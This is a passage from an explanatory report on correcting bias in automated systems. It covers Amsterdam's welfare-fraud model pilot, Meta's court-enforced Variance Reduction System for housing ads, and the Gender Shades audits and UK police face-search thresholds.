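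The pilot's design makes this hard to settle. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' finding has more public evidence behind it, because it published the data it analyzed, but neither account shows the clear improvement the city had expected based on its tests.

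### Why the bias changed direction

The model flagged too many people because its training data overrepresented cases worth investigating. They made up more than half of the data, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why different groups were now worse off.

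Chance may account for some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of 22%. The z statistic used in the pymetrics study would be 1.4, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 160 men and 195 women wrongly flagged, the gap would still be 22%, but z would be 2.1, which is barely statistically significant. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

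Reweighing may also have been poorly suited to the city's measure of bias. Ionescu and colleagues point out that it pushes a model towards flagging every group equally often, even when its users want to equalise errors. Amsterdam wanted the share of people wrongly flagged to be equal across groups. Suppose reweighing had led the original model to flag 42% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with the same proportion of each group's flags wrong as before. The model would then have wrongly flagged 16.6% of Dutch applicants and 14% of non-Dutch ones, reversing the bias by the city's measure.

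The correction seems to have closed the gap in the tests without reversing it, but it could have gone too far in the pilot. The simulations include one such case, in which a decision tree (a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions) had almost no gap in false negatives until reweighing created one of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. But overcorrection does not easily explain why the bias against men also reversed, since the city had not tried to correct it.

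A change in the applicants could have affected both. Smart Check had information about people's nationality and sex only through proxies such as their addresses and earlier benefits. If these proxies related differently to nationality, sex or mistakes in 2023, a correction designed for earlier applicants would no longer fit, much as corrected medical models lost their fairness at new hospitals. The pilot ran for only a few months, and no published analysis seems to show whether these relationships had changed.

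Biased labels are another possibility. The city admitted that staff used subjective judgement when they labelled the training cases, and they may have been stricter with migrants. That could explain the original bias and help to explain the reversal, because staff also decided which of the model's flags were wrong. If they were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, they would have confirmed more of the flags on migrants, and the model would have seemed biased against Dutch people. Caseworkers would have seemed biased against the same groups as the model, and in the pilot they did. This is suggestive, but testing it would require several people to judge the same applications without knowing who had applied.

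The evidence therefore suggests that a badly set threshold caused the excess flags, but it does not show what caused the reversal. The evidence is also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so Lighthouse Reports sent the city tests to run and received only totals. When the city repeated its earlier analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results.

### The decision to stop

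In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The safeguards arguably worked, because the city set conditions in advance, measured the results and stopped when the model failed, after it had assessed fewer than 1,600 people. Rotterdam's officials, by contrast, kept using their model despite knowing of a disparity. But Amsterdam's pre-launch tests had produced misleading results, and the city discovered this only through a trial on real applicants, some of whom faced needless investigations.

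De Zwart thinks the city should never have built the model. Shortly before officials stopped the pilot, he argued in a recommendation to them that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), a briefing on Dutch policy, calls for a ban on using self-learning algorithms in live decisions. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026).

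Many benefit recipients share these doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between slower decisions by people and faster but less accurate ones by AI. Recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept AI, and non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it. Many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI were equally fast and accurate, so a fairer model might not have satisfied Amsterdam's Participation Council.

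De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted to try again, with perhaps another 12 months of testing and refinement. A higher threshold and a larger sample would have been sensible next steps. A longer trial might have shown whether the reversal was real, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a model suspected of bias, unless the city had returned to checking flags without consequences for those flagged. Bodaar has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

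Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls stopping it "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has biases of its own. Stopping the model probably made little difference to which groups were worse off, since in the pilot both the model and the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. It may have reduced the number of investigations. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody tried to correct systematically. One answer is that a single model applies its faults to every application, while caseworkers differ from one another. This justifies being careful with models, but not leaving a measured human bias uncorrected. The city promised a report on bias among the people who handle welfare cases, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

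## The legal settlement that changed Meta's ad delivery

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in 2022 to correct how it delivers housing ads in the United States. Unlike Amsterdam, which corrected its welfare model voluntarily and could abandon it at any time, Meta was bound by a settlement with numerical targets, an outside reviewer and a judge who could enforce it. Meta met the targets in the results made public. But independent researchers found that the correction made ads reach fewer people for the same money. It also reduced bias much less in job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover.

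### How an auction can skew an ad's audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as adults in one city, and Facebook then decides which of those people see the ad. Early complaints were about the advertiser's choice. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) recounts that ProPublica showed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude ethnic groups from housing ads. In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and zip code from the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. This did not prevent skewed delivery, in which Facebook shows an ad mostly to one group even though the advertiser didn't ask it to.

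Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

**total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score**

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment and bids $10 for a click. Facebook predicts from past activity on the site that Paul, who is white, has a 2% chance of clicking and that James, who is Black, has a 1% chance. If the quality score adds $0.05, the ad is worth $0.25 in Paul's auction and $0.15 in James's. If the best rival in both auctions is a shoe ad worth $0.20, the difference in predicted clicks means that Paul sees the apartment ad and James sees the shoe ad.

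Prices can skew delivery too. When Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with different daily budgets, the audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses those auctions.

### Testing the system as a customer

Ali and colleagues had no access to Facebook's code or user data. They spent over $8,500 on ads, as any customer could, and used the delivery reports that Facebook gives its advertisers. They ran the ads they wanted to compare at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they all faced the same competition.

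The reports showed recipients' gender and region but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include it. They uploaded a list of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so the region where an ad appeared indicated the recipient's race.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Among the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%. They could not say how typical these ads were.

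Facebook seemed to choose an ad's audience by analysing its picture, without waiting to see who clicked. The researchers took photographs that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Among American users, the audience for the ads with "male" pictures was still about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones.

### Jobs with the same requirements

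American law allows job ads to favour qualified people, so Facebook could have argued that fewer women are qualified for logging jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested that defence by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
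|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women, from a British report) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (17.9% across the industry) | A jeweller (62% across the industry) |

If delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should have reached about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair on three audiences and applied the same z test as the pymetrics study. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap, and the ad that reached a larger share of women was the one for the company whose existing workforce had a larger share of women. For example, more women saw the Netflix job than the Nvidia one.

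On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and barely so. This suggests that an ad auction need not produce such a skew, though LinkedIn hid the location of 31–43% of recipients, and therefore their gender.

For these ads, the researchers asked each platform to find people likely to respond. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but seven of nine were still significant. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

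### What the settlement required

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in both the targeting and the delivery of housing ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" about delivery. Ali and colleagues published theirs a few weeks later. The Justice Department took over the case and filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day in June 2022. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but accepted these terms for housing ads:

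- It would withdraw Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and continue to exclude targeting options that describe protected characteristics.
- It would build a system that brought the people who see a housing ad closer, by sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it.
- It would report the results every four months to an independent reviewer. Meta would propose and pay the reviewer, but the Justice Department could object to its choice.
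- It would pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

Special Ad Audience was itself an earlier fix, which Meta had made by modifying an older tool under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, cite an audit that found persistent demographic bias in both tools.

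The two sides left the numerical targets for later. If they had failed to agree on them, the settlement would have lapsed and Meta would have faced the lawsuit again, but they reached agreement in January 2023. One target was for at least 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions (displays of the ad) to have a racial gap of 10% or less. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the Justice Department could start a dispute process that might end in court. New York's hiring law, by contrast, sets no pass mark. Eggerton reports in *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* that, according to the Justice Department, no court had overseen Meta's ad targeting and delivery before.

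### How the correction works

Meta called its new system the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. "Variance" here means the gap between two audiences, not the statistical measure. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they and other Meta staff built it. It works like this:

1. VRS estimates the make-up of the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so heavy users count more.
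2. As the ad runs, VRS counts its impressions by sex and race. The people who see it are the actual audience. Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate race from surname and zip code, using census statistics. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.
3. VRS calculates the gap. It takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the impressions, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the total.
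4. In each new auction, a model predicts whether showing this person the ad would narrow the gap. The model receives a numerical summary of the person's activity but not their sex or race.
5. VRS raises the bid if the answer is yes and can lower it if the answer is no. Meta set the increase so that it would take a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time.
6. After a batch of impressions, VRS measures the gap again.

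Raising the landlord's bid by 60% for James makes the ad worth $0.21, enough to beat the shoe ad. Cutting it by 30% for Paul makes the ad worth $0.19, so he sees the shoe ad instead. Like the bias, the correction depends on proxies, because the model can help James's group only if people's activity reveals something about their race.

The next table shows how to calculate the gap for an invented ad with 2,000 impressions.

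| Group | Share of eligible audience | Impressions without VRS | Impressions with VRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 1,320 (66%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Black | 20% | 240 (12%) | 340 (17%) |
| Hispanic | 15% | 220 (11%) | 260 (13%) |
| Other | 10% | 220 (11%) | 200 (10%) |

Without VRS, the differences are 11, 8, 4 and 1 points. They add up to 24, and the gap is half of that, or 12%. To match the eligible audience, 240 of the 2,000 impressions would have to go to people in other groups. With VRS, the differences are 5, 3, 2 and 0 points, and the gap is 5%.

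A 10% limit can still allow an ad to exclude a small group entirely. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience but never sees the ad, and the other groups receive the impressions it would have had, the gap is exactly 10% and the ad passes.

### The compliance figures

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing ads from May to August 2024. The table shows the share of ads within each limit.

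| Gap | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, though about 16% of ads still had a racial gap above 10%. The figures do not show how many ads would have had one without VRS. In a two-week live test, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the best version of VRS cut the number of ads with gaps above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. If it worked equally well in 2024, roughly 35% of ads would have had a racial gap above 10% without it.

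Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both used totals that Meta had supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, could not inspect Meta's internal data and received no information about costs, so it could check Meta's arithmetic more easily than the counts behind it. Guidehouse did test Meta's methods on invented data and found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, but it considered Meta's cutoff of 50% reasonable.

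### An outside test of the correction

Imana and colleagues wanted to compare identical ads with and without VRS. They could not leave a housing ad unlabelled, because Meta might have rejected it, so they labelled other ads as housing. They made 36 comparisons using ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. In each, they ran one copy with the housing label and one without, spending $20 on each copy over 24 hours.

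In all 18 comparisons by race, VRS reduced the gap from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. Gender gaps were mostly below 5% even without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers did not know the true makeup of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. That method is partly circular, since those ads are bound to cluster around their own average. But the estimate of 42% Black users is close to the 43% they calculated separately from the accounts that matched their voter lists, which makes the result more convincing.

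The copies with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Making groups more equal without making anyone better off is called levelling down. The two copies ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs.

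The settlement allowed this because its targets concern only how an ad's impressions are divided. Upturn (2025), an American non-profit, objects in its explainer on VRS that nothing in the terms stops the total number of impressions from falling. The targets are also based on impressions rather than people, so if the eligible audience is half male, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a gap of zero.

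The targets also weight all ads above the minimum size equally. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

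The loss of reach may be avoidable. When Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than VRS did with the same budget. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget for them using the race estimates it already makes. An equal split doesn't guarantee equal impressions, so Meta would still have to measure the gap.

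### Beyond housing, and after June 2026

In 2023 Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States. Imana and colleagues tested the hair product ad under those labels too, on three audiences. Without VRS, 60–65% of its impressions went to Black users. That share fell to 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, close to Black users' estimated 42% share of the eligible audience, but only to 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

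The housing version of VRS therefore removed nearly all of this ad's racial gap, while the voluntary version removed roughly a quarter. We can't tell from one ad how VRS treats job and credit ads in general, and Meta had published no targets for them. But Meta already had a more effective correction and seems to have applied it fully only where the settlement required it.

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice. It is unclear whether the two sides extended it or whether Meta still runs VRS. The latest reviewer's report on the department's case page, which was last updated in January 2025, is from October 2024, with an update that December. Unless the two sides extended the settlement, it no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or pay for a review. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but federal agencies have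 since retreated from cases about unintended disparities.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes the launch of VRS for housing ads in the United States, and it is not clear whether the company has used it in any other country. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann note that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch repeated the early Facebook experiments with European audiences and found similar skew.

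## Face recognition: biases fixed after publicity and a bias kept in use

Meta corrected its ads most fully where a court could enforce the change. Companies sometimes fix a biased product without a court order, after an audit has publicly named them. The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. British police, by contrast, learned privately in 2024 that their face search tool was biased, corrected it, and then undid the correction a month later.

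Gender Shades tested classifiers, which put a face into a category, whereas the police tool compares a face with millions of stored photographs to identify the person. A classifier's mistake may do no more than insult or inconvenience someone, but a mistake by the police tool can make someone a suspect.

### An audit that named its targets

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Other firms rent these classifiers and build them into their own apps, so a fault in one can spread to many products. The researchers used them as any customer could and needed no access to the code.

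Buolamwini and Gebru needed better test pictures, because standard collections of faces were up to 77% male and up to 95% lighter-skinned. A classifier could score well overall on these while doing badly with darker-skinned faces, as the invented lender's model did with its smaller group. They gathered photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a standard medical scale, and the researchers grouped the ratings as "lighter" or "darker". In the resulting set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 44.6% of the faces were women's and 46.4% were darker-skinned.

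IBM's classifier got 12.1% of the faces wrong overall: 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have understated the problem. The other two classifiers also did worst with darker-skinned women.

The researchers then followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. They sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without naming the companies in it, and published the names in February 2018.

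### The second audit

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three companies' products. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small American firm.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Days from private warning to new version |
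|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their errors for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM released its new version first but improved least, and its classifier still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. Kairos and Amazon misclassified no lighter-skinned men.

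IBM had reported a much lower error rate for its new version, 3.5% for darker-skinned women. It ran its own copy of the test and counted only the answers in which the classifier had at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Both figures may be correct, but a customer whose app has to classify everyone would get an error rate closer to 17%.

The three companies reduced the bias without the kind of trade-off that the COMPAS dispute made famous. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and none of them became worse at classifying lighter-skinned men. Every face in the test had a correct answer, so it was mathematically possible for a classifier to get all of them right.

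### Did publicity cause the repair?

The timing suggests that publicity prompted the fixes, as does the fact that IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, provide a comparison. In 2018 their overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6% were close to those of the named companies a year earlier, which ranged from 6.2% to 12.1%.

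The comparison is fairly weak, however. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. The researchers used only these two companies for comparison and did not choose them at random. The named companies might have been planning to collect more varied pictures anyway.

Of the two companies, Kairos is more relevant to the belief that awareness is enough. Its founder responded publicly to Gender Shades and wrote that the issue resonated with him as a minority founder in the industry, but its classifier still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Kairos may have lacked the money or time to fix it. But its case fits Raji and Buolamwini's explanation that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each, because none wanted to be the last with a biased product. Optum faced no such comparison when researchers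 found the bias in its health score.

### Fixing the test or fixing the bias

A company that knows how outsiders will test its product can raise its score on that test without improving much else. The named companies could not have trained on the benchmark itself, because the researchers had not given it to anyone before the second audit. But their paper explained how to rebuild it, and IBM did. The benchmark's official portraits are also easy test images because they are well lit and the subjects face the camera. Raji and Buolamwini accepted that the new versions might do worse on other faces and recommended testing them on a separate balanced set.

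A repair to gender classification is also little evidence about bias in face matching. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, most of the industry. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women. Because these were different products doing a different task, the results do not show that the earlier repairs had failed, but they do show that the audit's publicity had not eliminated the more dangerous bias in face matching.

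The companies seem to have fixed their systems mainly by collecting more varied data, which raised a problem of consent. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, although the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

Publicity eventually affected sales of face recognition as well as the software itself. Shareholders, civil rights groups and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and federal agencies. In June 2020, during nationwide protests about racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not supply police until Congress passed a law on the technology.

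### How a face search uses a threshold

British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014. An officer submits a probe, which is a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software compares it with more than 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. This is retrospective face recognition, as opposed to the live kind, in which cameras scan people in the street. Police in England and Wales used retrospective face recognition 252,798 times in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

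The software gives each comparison a similarity score from 0 to 1 and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Suppose police search for a burglar. The database holds a photograph of him, which scores 0.83, and one of an innocent man who looks like him, which scores 0.78.

- With a threshold of 0.75, the search returns both men, and officers have to work out which is the burglar.
- With a threshold of 0.80, it returns only the burglar.
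- With a threshold of 0.85, it returns nobody, and police miss the burglar.

If police had never arrested the burglar, his photograph would not be in the database, and a search at the lower threshold would return only the innocent man. Officers do not know before a search whether the database includes the culprit.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory recruited 401 people from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets. The laboratory used custody-style photographs of them, photographs taken with phones and ordinary cameras, and selfies. It hid one custody-style photograph of each person among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split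 equally between Asian, Black and white men and women.

The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches with the person's picture in the database, and the software ranked that picture first in 3,510 of them (99.9%). The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches without the person's picture in the database, so any match had to be false. The table shows how the threshold affected each kind of search.

| Threshold | Searches that missed a person who was in the database | Searches that returned someone when the person was not in it |
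|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The last column shows the false positive rate per search, rather than per person. The next table breaks this rate down by the ethnicity and sex of the person in the probe, and adds missed matches at the strictest threshold.

| Person in the probe | False positive rate at 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | Missed at 0.90 |
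|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise. White people made up about 42% of the volunteers, so they probably accounted for about 1,600 of the searches, and 0.04% of those is about one false match. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly, though the difference between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was only about five times the rate for white women, but the gap between them was 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80. The rate was also higher for people under 42 than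 for older people.

A false match harms the person wrongly picked out of the database, who is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated which groups the false top matches would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up about 69% of the probes but 29% of the false top matches. Asian men would make up 7% of the probes and 27% of the false top matches, and Black women 1% and 9%.

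Those shares depend on both the software and whom the police search for. When the laboratory assumed equal numbers of probes from each group, the share of false matches that fell on Black women rose from 9% to 37%. The laboratory notes that the choice of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Its test database also held equal numbers from each group, which the real one presumably does not, so the figures show a tendency rather than what happens in practice.

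The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so each probe is more likely to resemble a stranger. If each set of 180,000 photographs carried the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% across 19 million photographs. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows why a threshold that seems safe in a test may not be safe in use.

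### A correction that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". Their article uses documents obtained by the Guardian and the journalism organisation Liberty Investigates. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. But according to the council's own documents, the higher threshold had also significantly reduced the impact of the bias by race, age and sex.

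Raising the threshold is an unusually easy correction, because it needs no new data or training and officials can apply it to every force at once. It is just as easy to undo, and the police, unlike Meta, had no numerical target to meet and no outside reviewer to object.

Raising the threshold also doesn't remove the cause of the bias, which the laboratory's test did not investigate. The software apparently gives higher scores to pairs of different Black women than to pairs of different white women, perhaps because its developers trained it on fewer Black women's faces. A higher threshold prevents most of those false matches but doesn't change the scores. It also has a side effect, as the table shows. At 0.90 nobody is falsely matched, but the software misses 13.1% of Black people who are in the database, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people. A missed match harms the victim of the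 crime rather than the person sought, so the harm is of a different kind, but it is still unequal across racial groups.

In theory, police could use a separate threshold for each group. In the test, a threshold of 0.75 for white people and one between 0.80 and 0.85 for Black people would have given both groups a false positive rate of about 2.4%. But someone would have to classify every face by race before searching, and people would be treated differently based on a protected attribute to equalize the false positive rates.

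### What the lost leads were worth

The fall from 56% to 14% means that 420 fewer of every 1,000 searches produced a possible match. Whether this was a serious loss depends on how many of those 420 matches were correct. If nearly all were wrong, the higher threshold spared officers pointless work and kept innocent people from suspicion, but if most were right, hundreds of suspects went unidentified. The published extracts from the documents do not give the number of correct matches, and the count of leads includes false matches.

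The police complaint may have been justified, at least in part. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 7 points, but the pictures were sharp and mostly well posed. The right person's photograph will score lower against a blurred image from a security camera, so a strict threshold would miss more real suspects than it did in the test.

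The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches by Police Scotland (2%). The total combines searches of the Police National Database and of a separate database of child abuse images, and the count of matches may miss successes that nobody recorded. Even so, 2% is far below 56%, which suggests that a possible match is often not useful.

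A police face recognition system can have a threshold at which most matches are correct. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The police could not simply copy that threshold to the system that searches 19 million photographs, because the live cameras use different software and compare faces with a list of wanted people.

### Fourteen months before the regulator knew

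The first signs of the bias appeared before the 2024 warning. The Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021 and tested it the next year. In those tests it returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, some fourteen months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". The public learned of the bias on 5 December, when the government published the test results alongside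 a consultation on police use of the technology. A week later, journalists reported that police had corrected the bias and then brought it back.

The Home Office described the problem as one that arises "in a limited set of circumstances", which is fair because the bias almost disappears at a threshold of 0.85. But the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police were using, so outsiders could not tell from the published test whether those circumstances were rare or routine.

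### The case for keeping the tool

The government first argues that the tool is useful. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) says that face searches have cut the time needed to identify a suspect from about fourteen days to minutes. A slower investigation can also harm people, including the victims of someone who remains free.

Its second argument is that software never makes the decision alone. A later version, *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, explains that a specially trained operator first compares the returned photographs with the probe image. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these safeguards, according to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan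 ID v55*. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Third, the Home Office had already bought a new algorithm. It told Wilding and Boffey that independent tests had found "no statistically significant bias" in the algorithm, and that the algorithm would be tested further early in 2026.

Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that the episode raised the question of whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and noted that false matches also waste police time. Liberty, a civil rights organisation, asked how many people the police had wrongly identified in thousands of searches a month. The association of the elected commissioners who oversee local forces accepted that no one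 was known to have been harmed, but said this was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and someone questioned and released may never learn that a face search was the reason. Police can also miss these errors if they do not record why someone became a suspect, just as the lender in the invented example never found out about the good customers it refused.

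### Whether the human checks work

Even reliable human checks would not necessarily remove the disparity. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom is in the database. At the rates the laboratory found with a threshold of 0.80, the software would return false matches in 99 searches for Black women and one for a white woman. If the checkers caught 90% of the false matches in each group, about 10 would remain for Black women and an average of 0.1 for white women. The checks would prevent most of the harm, but Black women would still be falsely matched 99 times as often as white women. Checking is also hard, because the software has picked out the most similar faces among 19 million.

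The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the safeguards, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of their findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but did not always check enough. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes reliable matches less likely.

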